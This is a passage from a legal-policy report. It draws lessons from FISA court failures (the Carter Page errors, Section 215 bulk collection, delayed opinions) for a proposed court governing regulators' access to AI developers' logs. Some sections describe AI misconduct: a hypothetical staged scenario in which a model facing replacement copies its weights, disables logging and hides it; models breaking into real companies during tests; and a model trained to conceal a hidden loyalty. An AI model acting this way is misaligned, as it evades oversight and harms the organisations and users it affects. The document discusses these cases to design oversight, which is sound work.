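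Situation B justifies a one-sided application and a surprise inspection. The secrecy should end when inspectors arrive or, if a cloud company makes the copy, within about three days after it finishes. A sensible limit for the whole operation would be fourteen days, the longest officers normally have to carry out an ordinary federal search warrant. The developer should then get the order and an inventory, with perhaps a week to object before the regulator reads the logs. If the logs suggested an immediate danger to life, the judge could let officials read the relevant part sooner. The employee's identity could stay in a sealed annex while the risk of retaliation lasted, unless the regulator needed the employee to testify.

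The case for FISA's kind of secrecy is strongest in Situation C. An engineer who learned of the investigation could warn the foreign service, destroy evidence or leave the country. Even years later, disclosure might help that service identify an informant. If the government prosecutes and uses the surveillance as evidence, FISA requires it to notify the engineer. Otherwise the engineer may never find out, even if the suspicion was mistaken. Never finding out is a real harm to an innocent person, so it would be reasonable for a judge to reconsider the secrecy at fixed intervals after the surveillance ends.

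The employer in Situation C, unlike the engineer, is the likely victim. A few trusted members of its security staff may need to know from the start to provide the records. Investigators might want a short delay before telling anyone else, in case the engineer has accomplices. But a developer that does not know about a theft cannot protect its weights, and losing them could do more harm than losing a chance to watch the spy. It seems reasonable to limit the delay in telling senior managers who are not under suspicion to 30 days, which a judge could renew on new facts.

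Situation D may justify a longer delay than Situation B because the leaders under suspicion might be able to retrain the model to hide its loyalty. If they learned how investigators had detected it, they could also train the model to pass the same test. Investigators would need copies of the model and its training records, and time to test them, before the leaders found out. If a cloud company holds the files, it could make the copies secretly. The secrecy would again be limited to 30 days at first and extended only on new facts. If the developer holds the only copies, inspectors would have to arrive unannounced and take them immediately, which would end the secrecy that day.

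The judge in Situation D would also have to consider the people using the model. Customers or government departments might be relying on a system that works against them, and each extension would leave them exposed for longer. Once investigators have secure copies, there is little reason to hide the order from the leaders, but the test methods could remain in a sealed annex until testing finishes. If the evidence of a hidden loyalty is already strong, the government should warn the most exposed users before the 30 days end, even if the warning alerts the leaders.

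## Factual errors in applications that only the government saw

In Daoud's case, Judge Rovner worried that a false statement in a FISA application could go uncorrected because the person able to correct it never sees it. Five years later, the Justice Department's Inspector General examined the FBI's files behind four applications to watch one man and found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. Four different judges had approved them without knowing about these errors and omissions. Outsiders hardly ever get to check a FISA application, so this review and the audits that followed are the best evidence of how one-sided applications go wrong.

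### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page had been a foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. On 31 July 2016 the FBI began investigating whether people in the campaign were coordinating with Russia's efforts to interfere in the election, and in August it opened a case on Page. Agents wanted a FISA order that month. According to *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (Horowitz, 2019), FBI lawyers considered it a "close call" whether the evidence amounted to probable cause, and the government did not apply.

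On 19 September 2016 the investigators received six reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer. Fusion GPS, a Washington research firm, had hired him to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The investigators went back to the lawyers the same day. The government filed its first application on 21 October 2016 and renewal applications on 12 January, 7 April and 29 June 2017. A different judge approved each one, and the surveillance lasted about 11 months.

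In the first application, the FBI described Russia's interference in the election, an apparent Russian offer to help the campaign, and Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers. It said Page had told an informant that some Russians had given him an "open checkbook" to fund a think tank. It relied entirely on Steele for its allegation that Page was coordinating with the Russian government on the election.

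The judge did learn of some weaknesses. The application included Page's public denials. A senior Justice Department lawyer had repeatedly asked about Steele's possible bias, so the application had a footnote saying that whoever hired Steele was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign. But the FBI vouched for Steele by describing his earlier reporting as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", when most of it was uncorroborated and prosecutors had never used any of it in court.

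The FBI also did not disclose that another US government agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and that he had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI was citing his contact with one of those officers as evidence against him. The Justice Department lawyer drafting the application had asked the FBI's case agent whether Page had any such relationship with the other agency. The agent replied that it was "dated" and fell outside the relevant period, although the other agency had already given the FBI the correct dates.

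The case got weaker as the surveillance went on. In January 2017 FBI staff interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted key parts of his reports. The FBI mentioned the interview in its last two renewal applications but said only that the source had been "truthful and cooperative". A judge would naturally have assumed that the source had supported Steele's reports.

Before the final renewal, the agent who had to swear to the facts wanted a definite answer on whether Page had ever been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into an email from that agency and forwarded it to him. The agent relied on it and signed. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to a false-statement charge and received probation.

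Of the 17 problems Horowitz found, seven were in the first application. The government repeated all seven in the renewals, which contained ten more. The problems fall into four groups by subject.

| Subject | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Steele's record, motives and clients | 7 | Overstated his past reliability; left out that he was "desperate" for Trump to lose and that his reports were going to Clinton's campaign |
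| Page's own conduct and statements | 5 | Left out his work with the other agency and his denial, to an informant, that he had met the Russians named in Steele's reports |
| Steele's sources | 2 | Left out that Steele had called one of them a "boaster", and that his main source contradicted him |
| Statements by other people | 3 | Left out two denials by another campaign adviser that the campaign was involved with the hacked emails |

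Horowitz found no evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the order or that the case agents had intentionally misled anyone, but he did not find the agents' explanations satisfactory. Most said they did not know why they had left something out, or that they had not thought it important. For anyone designing a one-sided procedure, this is more worrying than the altered email, because officials who are convinced of their case can leave out the best evidence against it without meaning to deceive the judge.

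More internal review might not have helped. Unusually many senior officials read the first application before it went to the court, but they too had only the facts the agents had passed on.

### The court's response

The court's rules require the government to correct a material misstatement or omission as soon as it discovers one. According to Georgetown Law's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, the government had already sent correction letters about Page by 5 December 2019, when the court issued an order about the altered email. On 17 December, after Horowitz had published his findings, Judge Rosemary Collyer gave the government until 10 January to explain how it would make its applications reliable. She wrote that the frequency of the errors "calls into question whether information contained in other FBI applications is reliable", as quoted in the ACLU's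 *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2020).

The Justice Department then conceded that the last two Page applications had lacked probable cause, which made those orders invalid. The FBI agreed to sequester the information from all four while related lawsuits and investigations continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*. The surveillance had ended more than two years earlier. The Justice Department inspector general's office had access to more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews to uncover the problem, which the judges had not detected.

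### Whether the Page case was unusual

In 2000 the government admitted to the FISA court that about 75 of its applications contained errors. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, which require the agent to keep a file of documents supporting every factual claim in an application. A supervisor must check the file before the application goes to the court.

Auditors visited eight FBI field offices in early 2020 to check whether agents were following this rule, and examined 29 applications to watch or search US persons. They chose the 29 by judgement from a period in which the FBI made 3,399 such applications, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). Because the sample was not random, it cannot be used to estimate the error rate in the rest.

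The FBI could not find the original files for four of the 29 applications. In each of the other 25, the auditors found claims that the file contradicted or did not clearly support. They counted about 20 apparent problems per application on average, and about 65 in the worst one. After the auditors reported these early results in March 2020, Judge James Boasberg observed that none of the 29 applications had a file that supported every claim the application made.

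FBI lawyers then rechecked all 29 applications, this time also looking for support outside the files. The Justice Department told the court that 27 of the applications contained a total of 209 errors. It classed four as material, meaning they could have influenced a judge's finding of probable cause, but concluded that none had undermined such a finding.

The full audit, in September 2021, added another 209 claims for which the FBI had found adequate support outside the file where it belonged. Among more than 7,000 applications made between January 2015 and March 2020, at least 183 (under 3%) had a missing or incomplete file.

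A commentary in Lawfare agreed with the department that the errors were mostly technical and had not changed any ruling. The details partly support this. Of the 205 errors that the department considered immaterial, 38 were typing mistakes and 42 were wrong dates. In one of the 205, an agent quoted someone as writing "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready".

Other errors in the same group look more serious. One application stated that a target had just returned from the country that worried investigators, but the file showed that the target had returned from a different continent. The department considered this error immaterial too. It was judging its own applications, and nobody representing the targets could dispute its conclusions.

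The audit's design is a bigger reason for caution. The auditors checked whether the file supported what an application said, but they did not look for relevant facts that the application left out, and omissions were the main problem in the Page case. An application could pass the audit and still lack a fact that would have changed the judge's mind. The low number of material errors is therefore weak evidence that the applications were fair, though the audit is good evidence that agents neglected the Woods Procedures.

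### What approval rates can show

Critics often call the FISA Court a rubber stamp. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. The court's defenders usually reply that this count leaves out most of the judges' work, because the government changes or withdraws weak applications before any formal ruling.

The government must submit a proposed application to the FISA court at least seven days before it wants a ruling, according to a Justice Department report on its use of FISA. It may then revise the application before filing a final version, or withdraw it. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months.

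Since 2015 the law has required the courts to publish their own figures each year, in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. These figures count proposed applications, so they show more of the changes than a count of final applications would. In 2017, when judges renewed the Page surveillance three times, there were 1,614 proposed applications across all of FISA's powers. The court granted 1,147 as proposed (71%), modified 391 (24%), denied 50 in part (3%) and denied 26 in full (under 2%). These numbers describe the court at the time of the Page case, not today, and the courts have since published newer figures, including a report for 2024.

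These numbers are fairly good evidence against the claim that the judges approve whatever they receive. A high approval rate can also mean that officials hold back their weaker cases, as the FBI did with Page in August 2016. Judges also approve nearly all applications for criminal wiretaps.

Approval rates are a poor measure of whether applications are accurate. A judge can shorten an order or demand more detail about a source, but cannot correct an omission that nobody has mentioned. The Page applications would have been just as misleading if the court had rejected half of the others it received that year. For a court that reviewed requests for developers' logs, a more useful figure would be how often later checks against the regulator's files found that an application had misled the judge.

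### The repairs, and which are still in force

The FBI first responded with 12 corrective actions, mainly new forms, checklists and training. Judge Boasberg found some of them promising but wanted more. His March 2020 order required the case agent and the government's lawyer to attest that, to the best of their knowledge, each new application "fairly reflects" any information that might cast doubt on the facts or on probable cause. He also barred FBI staff facing disciplinary proceedings from working on applications.

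Since July 2021 the FBI has also required supporting files for applications for business records and for devices that record whom a person contacts, as well as for wiretaps and searches. An agent who works on the case now normally swears to the application. Previously a manager at headquarters did, typically without detailed knowledge of the case. Justice Department lawyers planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications they would check. In May 2020 they also began checking a sample of applications for missing facts, which addresses the main gap in the Inspector General's audit.

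In 2024 Congress passed a law with several reforms. Klein (2026) told a Senate committee in *Review and Reform* that all factual claims must now be in a sworn statement, extensions must go back to the judge who approved the original surveillance, and misconduct in preparing applications carries higher penalties. The same law added the limits on press reports and political research, and the duty to include facts that could undermine the government's case.

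Most of this remains in force after the June 2026 sunset, which left the rules for individual wiretaps and searches in place. The duties to swear to the facts and to disclose contrary facts therefore still apply to a case like Page's, and the court's rule on correcting errors is also unaffected.

The Woods Procedures are less secure because they are FBI policy, which the FBI could weaken without asking Congress, although the court would probably object. In March 2026 four senators from both parties introduced the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), which includes sections on stronger accuracy procedures and yearly reports on whether applications are accurate and complete.

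Klein argued that the 2024 changes needed time to work before Congress made further major ones. Goitein (2026), in *Review and Reform*, told the same hearing that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases. The two views are compatible on accuracy. The new duties should lead officials to knowingly withhold fewer facts, but they cannot make officials disclose facts that only the target knows.

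### Why AI logs are easier to misread

The judges in the Page case could at least understand why a secret meeting with a Russian official might matter, and why the accusation would be weaker if the meeting never happened. AI transcripts are harder to interpret. A model could write, in identical words, that it will switch off the program monitoring it, whether it was about to do so on a working system, playing a part that a user had asked for, or responding to a scene that the developer staged to see how it would behave.

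A generalist judge, like those on the FISA Court, would have trouble noticing what was missing from a transcript. The regulator's experts would do better, but they could also be wrong. Anthropic had all its records and still had to withdraw its first, confident explanation of why its models had attacked real systems. A regulator that sees only an excerpt should expect to revise its conclusions at least as often.

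The law should copy the FISA Court's rule on corrections. If the regulator's experts changed their interpretation after the judge signed the order, they would have to tell the judge immediately. They should also stop reading the logs until the judge decided whether the order still stood. In the Page case, the FBI learned in January 2017 that its main source might be unreliable, but the surveillance continued until September.

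One error found in the 2021 audit closely resembles a misread transcript. The FBI stated in an application that the target had expressed support for a particular organisation, but left out evidence in the file indicating that the target had said so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. The Justice Department counted this omission among the four material errors.

### A staged test presented as an escape attempt

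Suppose a contractor leaves a developer and gives the regulator four pages of a transcript. In these pages, a model finds a notice saying that staff will replace it the next day. It copies what it believes are its own weights to another machine, turns off a logging program and writes that nobody must find out. The regulator's experts reasonably conclude that the model has tried to escape human oversight. They fear that the developer will delete the evidence, so they ask a judge for three months of transcripts and staff messages without telling the company.

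In reality, the developer's safety team had written the notice and told the model to pursue its task at any cost. Both machines were dummies connected to nothing else, and the file of "weights" was empty. The contractor didn't have the setup record or the first page of the transcript, both of which included all of this.

A supporting file would not reveal the mistake, because every quotation in the application would match the four pages. The Woods Procedures have the same limit with informants, since agents have to prove that they reported an informant's words correctly but not that those words were true. A sworn statement would not help either, because the official would believe it. The duty to disclose contrary facts would help only if the regulator already had a clue, such as a file name that included the word "test".

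The rule that an applicant must explain where a tip came from might help a little more. A judge who learned that the contractor had worked on the safety team might ask whether the episode was an exercise, but probably only if the judge already knew that developers stage such scenes.

Two safeguards would reliably catch the mistake. The simpler is a rule that any application relying on a transcript must include the complete run, the model's instructions and the record of how staff set up the run, or state exactly which parts are missing. The regulator would have to disclose that it lacked the first page. The judge could then refuse the request for three months of logs and order only the rest of that run, including the first page, which would show that the scene was staged. If a cloud company held a copy, the regulator could get it without alerting the developer.

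The developer would also have a chance to object before anyone reads the logs. With advance notice, it could clear up the misunderstanding in an afternoon. If the judge allowed a surprise inspection, officials would copy and seal the logs, and the developer would have a week to respond, during which it would produce the setup record. The inspection would still have wasted time and been unpleasant for the staff, but no official would have read their messages.

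A developer should have to prove that an episode was a staged test, because a company could relabel a real escape attempt as a test afterwards. Developers could reduce this problem by sending an outside body a short, dated notice before each test. A regulator could check those notices in secret, including when it had good reason not to contact the company.

Even a genuine notice would not prove that the episode was harmless. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 also happened during tests, but the models reached real companies. The judge would need to know whether the machines in the transcript were dummies, which the developer's network records should show.

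## How a secret court's reading of the law went unchallenged

The judges who approved the surveillance of Carter Page relied on wrong facts. Judges who hear only the government can also get the law wrong, and a legal error can affect millions of people instead of one target. The clearest example is the secret court's reading of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which was FISA's main power over business records from 2001 to 2020. Section 215 is also the closest FISA has come to a power over developers' logs, because it was used to order companies to hand over records they kept for their own purposes.

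In 2006 the FISA Court began ordering phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) records covering most Americans' calls. The public learned of the orders from a leak in 2013. Two years later an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law the orders relied on had not allowed them.

### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed soon after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI ask the FISA Court to order any business to hand over "any tangible thing", instead of only the four kinds of business on the earlier list. In March 2006 Congress tightened the power by requiring the FBI to present facts that gave reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Courts also use "relevant" as the test for subpoenas and interpret it broadly. But a subpoena is issued for a particular inquiry, so a judge can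 ask how a given record relates to that inquiry.

The NSA had been collecting calling records in bulk since late 2001 on President Bush's authority alone. In 2006, the government asked the FISA Court to approve the same collection under Section 215, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

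The government argued that nobody knew which of billions of calls were terrorists'. It said analysts could find them by tracing chains of contacts, but only with a very large archive. It therefore considered every record in the archive relevant, though it conceded that a "substantial portion" would have nothing to do with terrorists. It also asked the judge to defer to the executive's view of which information mattered.

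This argument has some basis, because a search for unknown contacts does need the records of many people who turn out to be innocent. But it sets no limit on collection, since almost any record might prove useful if the government stored it with enough others. Under this reading, the word "relevant", which Congress had added as a limit, excluded very little.

An opposing lawyer would have had plenty to say. The Board lists several points that the government's legal memorandum did not discuss:

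- The memorandum relied on a 2004 decision in which the court had approved bulk collection of internet records. That programme covered only selected channels that were likely to carry terrorists' messages, but the phone programme had no such selection.
- The government wanted new calling records every day, and nothing in Section 215 clearly allowed an order for records that did not exist yet.
- Under the statute the FBI receives the records, but these went to the NSA.
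- Another federal law bars phone companies from giving customers' records to the government except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order is not on the list. The government raised this with the court only in late 2008.

On 24 May 2006 Judge Malcolm Howard signed a ten-page order granting the application. He recited the findings the statute required, stated that the application satisfied them, and spent much of the order on rules for storing and using the records. He did not explain why the records were relevant. He left no opinion that anyone could check, though he may have had a good answer to every objection on the list.

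The court renewed the order about every 90 days. *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata under Section 215* (2013), the U.S. government's defence of the programme, pointed out that judges had renewed it 34 times. Fourteen judges had signed these orders, but without written reasons it is impossible to tell whether the later judges examined the government's reading of the law again or mostly trusted the earlier signatures. Kaufman (2014), a lawyer for the ACLU, the civil liberties group that challenged the programme, argues in *How the Phone Dragnet Slipped Through Cracks in Oversight* that judges think harder about both sides when they know that other courts and the public will read their reasons.

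Secrecy also let the NSA misread the court's orders. The orders restricted searches of "archived" data, and the NSA told the court it had thought the restriction did not cover records that were still arriving. For more than two years it automatically compared incoming records with a list of phone numbers, most of which nobody had approved for searching. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in 2009 that the NSA's interpretation "strains credulity". The problem became known only because Justice Department lawyers attended an NSA briefing and reported it.

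### Why nobody stopped it

The phone companies could have challenged the orders before the FISA Court, but Judge Claire Eagan noted in August 2013 that none had. They had little reason to, because the records described their customers' lives and revealed few of the companies' own secrets. Customers could not sue a company that complied in good faith, and the orders forbade the companies to disclose them to customers.

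Congress extended Section 215 twice while the programme was running. Some members knew how the government was reading the law but could not discuss it in public. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned the Attorney General in September 2011 that officials were misleading the public about their legal authority for surveillance, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but anyone who wanted to pursue the warning had to guess what the senators meant.

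On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* reported on the programme, using documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The ACLU sued six days later. On 29 August Judge Eagan issued the first opinion explaining why the FISA Court thought the programme was lawful, more than seven years after Howard's order.

The Board disagreed with her by three votes to two. The majority concluded that the records could be called relevant to an FBI investigation only if the word had a circular and unlimited meaning. The government's supporters replied that Congress had accepted the court's reading by extending Section 215 without changing it. The majority answered that an extension cannot override what a statute plainly says, and that accepting the argument would weaken the public's ability to know the law and hold legislators responsible for it. That seems right, because most voters could not have known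 what Congress was extending. The Board also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

On 7 May 2015 three judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled unanimously for the ACLU. Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted", The Intercept (2015) reported. The government had compared its orders to grand jury subpoenas, which can also be very broad. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the judges replied that the subject of a grand jury's investigation limits what it can demand, whereas the government had not tied the calling records to any defined inquiry. They also said the orders reached "records that do not yet exist" (quoted by the digital-rights group EFF).

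The judges warned that the government's reading of Section 215 would allow it to collect not just phone records but "any other existing metadata available anywhere in the private sector", including financial and medical records (ACLU). An AI company's access records would easily have fitted that description.

The FISA Court kept to its reading of the law after Eagan's opinion was published, and renewed the programme again in January 2014. Publication mattered because people outside the court could read the argument and challenge it before other judges. A rule that only requires opinions to be published may therefore achieve little if nobody has the right to sue.

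### What is left of the power

Section 215 expired briefly on 1 June 2015, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. The act ended bulk collection by requiring each request to use a "specific selection term", such as a name or account number, to limit what the government gets. A regulator could similarly limit an order for AI logs to a named incident or set of test runs.

The broader power lapsed in March 2020, and the business-records section returned to its October 2001 text, which applies to a short list of businesses. The American Prospect describes an exception for investigations that began before the lapse and for suspected offences committed before it. The exception is still in use. In 2025 the number of unique identifiers, such as phone numbers or email addresses, in the information collected under it rose by 324% to more than 268,000. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan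 Center, a legal research and advocacy group, told the magazine that this was the highest figure ever "for an authority that literally doesn't exist anymore". The increase may come from one very large request, since the figure counts identifiers, not people under investigation.

The exception should not help a regulator examine a model's break-in during 2026. Situation C is less certain. If the FBI had been investigating the same foreign intelligence service since before March 2020, it might argue that the engineer's access records belonged to that old investigation. It could then seek them from the developer by showing that they were relevant, without showing probable cause against the engineer. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the FISA Court would accept that argument.

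### The duty to publish significant rulings

Before the leak, the government had released only a handful of the court's opinions. In 2010 it began trying to declassify the important ones, but more than two years later it had released none. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify*, a senior intelligence official says that they tried, but so much of each opinion was sensitive that redaction left no intelligible text of any consequence. The Justice Department had earlier told a court that any legal discussion would be "inextricably intertwined" with operational details.

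The 2015 act requires the Director of National Intelligence to review every FISA Court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law, and to publish as much of it as practicable. According to the text on GovInfo, the director may redact an opinion, or withhold it completely if national security requires. If the director withholds it completely, the Attorney General must write a public summary of the legal interpretation and state that the summary is not part of the court's opinion.

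A summary is a limited safeguard. The intelligence official had objected that it would give only the administration's understanding of what the court had decided. If the court ruled against the administration, the administration would still be the one describing the ruling.

The 2015 act also set no deadline for these reviews. Mackey (2019), in *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions*, wrote that a federal court had "blunted" the duty in a case about such opinions. In 2024 Congress required the director to finish each review as soon as practicable and within 180 days of starting it, but didn't specify when the review must start.

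### The ruling of 17 March 2026

The new deadline soon faced a serious test. On 17 March 2026 the FISA Court approved another year of surveillance under Section 702, through which agencies collected foreigners' messages, including those exchanged with Americans. But the judge objected to how agencies were searching the stored messages. Stricter rules apply when an analyst searches them for a particular American.

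The dispute is about what counts as a search. Suppose an analyst looks up a foreign target, gets a list of everyone the target has been in touch with, and then filters it to show only the messages with one American. The agencies could call this sorting the results of an earlier search. The judge reportedly treated the filtering as a new search for the American and ordered the agencies to rebuild their tools. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* attributes these details to *The New York Times*. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed them, so they are uncertain until the ruling is public.

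The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) explains that Justice Department staff had already discovered a similar FBI tool in August 2024, and that the department later told the court the FBI had switched it off. Searches made with that tool were missing from the official count, and agents had not recorded reasons for them or obtained approval. If the press reports are right, the agencies' narrow understanding of a "search" also made their published statistics on searches of Americans too low.

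The ruling mattered to Congress because Section 702 was about to expire. On 30 April Congress extended the section for 45 days. Wyden had wanted a shorter extension but obtained a concession, The Intercept (2026) reported. Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the administration that they expected it to release the ruling within 15 days (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, 2026). The administration had not released the ruling by 15 May, and it was still secret when Section 702 lapsed in June. Members of Congress could read the classified version, but they could not discuss it with voters or outside experts.

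Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, puts the legal deadline at 13 September, 180 days after the ruling. The government could argue for a later date, since the statute counts from the start of the review. But in a letter written no later than 1 May, Cotton and Warner said the review was already under way, so even on this reading the time ran out by 28 October.

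EPIC, a privacy group, requested the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 October. The intelligence director's office agreed to handle the request quickly but did not answer two later messages, and EPIC sued on 24 November. The ruling was still unpublished on 28 November, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026). Collection may continue until March 2027, and EPIC calls the ruling the only legal document that allows the programme to keep running.

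Wyden has also warned of another secret interpretation of Section 702, which he says several administrations have relied on. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that it comes from a different classified opinion and that some journalists have confused the two. The public can't judge how serious it is, though Wyden's warning about Section 215 proved well founded.

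### The government's reasons for the delay

Officials have said little to explain the missed dates. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), a summary of a *WIRED* investigation, gives the most complete account of their answers. Before the Senate confirmed him as intelligence director, Jay Clayton said the government was "working arduously to expeditiously declassify" the ruling. In July senators asked Attorney General Todd Blanche in writing whether he would declassify it by the 180-day deadline, and he answered "Yes." In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November.

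Such delays are usually meant to protect sources and methods, and that may well be the reason here. The judge had to describe how analysts search messages, and a foreign intelligence service might learn from that description what the agencies can find. But the law provides for redaction and, in extreme cases, a summary, and it makes no exception for rulings that are hard to redact.

An appeal may be another reason. According to Senator Alex Padilla, the Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling. Officials might prefer to wait for the Court of Review's decision before publishing, especially if they expect to win. But the statute has no exception for appeals either, and Congress may have to vote on reviving Section 702 before the appeal ends.

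It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from genuine difficulty and how much from reluctance to publish an embarrassing ruling during a debate in Congress. The government at least has a motive to hold the ruling back, and the law imposes almost no penalty for waiting. Collection continues whether or not the ruling is published, so the only real risk is a lawsuit, which could last longer than the debate.

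### Words a secret AI court could stretch

A law on access to developers' logs would also contain language that could be interpreted very broadly, as "relevant" was. Three terms from the AI bills and the standards already discussed seem especially easy to stretch.

The FRONTIER Act sets numerical thresholds for the harm in a "catastrophic risk," but the risk only has to be foreseeable, and the bill gives no minimum probability. Suppose a law let a regulator demand records relevant to such a risk. The regulator's lawyer could apply the 2006 argument about phone calls to transcripts, telling a judge in private that a model may do something dangerous in one run out of millions, that nobody can know in advance which run it will be, and that software can find it only by comparing all of them. Every transcript would then be relevant, including customers' conversations, and the developer would have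 to send new ones daily.

The argument might be even stronger for AI, because bulk inspection could be the only way to find some failures. Anthropic's first search of its own test runs missed an incident. Congress could reasonably decide to allow bulk inspection of test runs. But that choice involves weighing users' privacy, and a judge in a closed hearing, deciding what one word means, is badly placed to make it.

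The FRONTIER Act makes "necessary" a condition on what an auditor can see, and the word would also be a condition for secrecy if Congress kept FISA's necessity requirement. Most people would take it to mean that nothing milder would work, but lawyers can draw on a much looser meaning. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the word often means no more than "convenient, or useful". If a judge adopted that meaning in a sealed opinion, the regulator could get a secret order whenever secrecy was convenient, while the published law still appeared to require much more.

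A secret reading of a law can also be too narrow. The FRONTIER Act's risk summaries cover models that a company uses internally, but it is debatable whether testing a model counts as "using" it, and OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face. The same doubt could arise about a model that grades another model's training. If the regulator and a developer privately agreed that tests did not count, the public would wrongly believe that the law covered cases like OpenAI's. Neither side would have any reason to appeal. A competitor that followed the ordinary meaning would have to do extra work that was not legally required.

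Officials can reach secret understandings without a court, as they did with the unpublished terms of the voluntary testing framework. A court's secret ruling is worse in one way, because later judges are likely to follow it.

A developer that knows about an order has better reasons to fight it than the phone companies had, since the logs contain its own trade secrets. In Situation A, such challenges would probably expose many bad interpretations of the law. They are a less reliable check for product transcripts, because users have the most to lose. If the whole dispute stays sealed, other developers will not know what the judge decided or that the same reading now applies to them.

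### A publication rule for AI rulings

The rule should first require a judge who relies on a new interpretation of the law to explain it in writing when signing the order, or within about two weeks in an emergency. Howard's order would not have met this requirement.

The judge should then write the legal reasoning separately from the sensitive facts. The intelligence official who described the failed effort of 2010 said of this format, "That might work." Separating the two should be easier in AI cases than in spying cases, because most of the legal questions can be stated generally. For example, a court could announce that "internal use" includes tests of unreleased models without revealing how any company trains or tests its models.

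Some facts will still need protection. A developer should have perhaps 14 days to ask for redactions, and it should have to show that each passage would reveal a trade secret, such as a training method, and not merely embarrass it. Removing the company's name will often be pointless because there are so few large developers that readers could identify one from almost any description of an incident. Details of a security flaw should stay redacted until the developer has fixed it, and the judge should check on a set date whether it has.

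Publishing a legal ruling will occasionally give people a clue about the secret order behind it. If a court held for the first time that a hidden loyalty counts as a catastrophic risk, the leaders in Situation D might guess why the question had come up. The judge should be able to delay publishing the ruling until the order no longer needs to be secret.

The deadline should run from the date of the ruling, so nobody can postpone it by starting the review late. Sixty days seems enough for a ruling about a company's records, with extensions only for specific passages. The court should publish the opinion when the time is up, without waiting for the regulator. If a passage cannot be public even in general terms, the judge should write the summary.

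The regulator also needs to face a consequence for missing the deadline. A simple rule would bar it from using the new interpretation against anyone else, and from reading further logs under the existing order, until the opinion is public. Any copies would stay sealed and preserved in the meantime, so no evidence would be lost if the opinion were late. Officials who wanted to keep using a power would then have a reason to explain it promptly.

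Congress could create a way to disclose rulings that does not depend on the court or the regulator. The House Intelligence Committee can already vote to disclose classified information in the public interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. If the President objects within five days, the committee can ask the whole House to decide. A similar procedure for AI rulings would be useful, but it would need a majority vote, and a majority from the President's own party may not want to embarrass the administration.

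Developers and users whose records are covered by a published interpretation of the law should therefore be able to challenge it in an ordinary federal court. They should not have to prove that the regulator has already taken their records, because a secret order may leave them no way to find out.

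## Who can argue against the government

No phone company challenged the secret orders for customers' calling records in their first seven years. At least two other companies have fought surveillance demands in the FISA Court, and one of them won. Since 2015 the court has also appointed amici curiae ("friends of the court"), outside lawyers who give it arguments that the government leaves out. An AI developer could contest access to its own logs at least as well as those companies argued their cases. Its employees and users, whose messages are in the logs, would be harder to represent because their interests may differ from the company's.

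### Yahoo's challenge

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a stopgap law that let officials order communications companies to help monitor people reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo received some of these orders, called directives, later that year and refused to comply. The government asked the FISA Court to order Yahoo to comply.

Yahoo was arguing mainly for its customers' privacy. American courts don't usually let anyone sue over other people's rights, but the Court of Review held in *In re Directives* (Selya, 2008) that Yahoo could, because the act let a provider challenge "the legality of that directive" and put no limit on the grounds. Congress could write a one-sentence provision giving developers the same right to argue for their users.

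Yahoo had to argue without seeing part of the government's evidence, a classified appendix containing some of the safeguards that officials relied on. Yahoo's lawyer, who had a security clearance, asked for a copy redacted to that level. The judge instead let the government file the appendix ex parte, according to an opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2014), written in 2008 and declassified six years later. In a brief quoted in emptywheel's *The Shell Game the Government Played During Protect America Act Challenge* (2016), the government argued that no court in about thirty years of FISA had found it necessary to disclose such documents. But those earlier cases mostly involved people accused of spying or terrorism, whereas nobody suspected Yahoo of anything.

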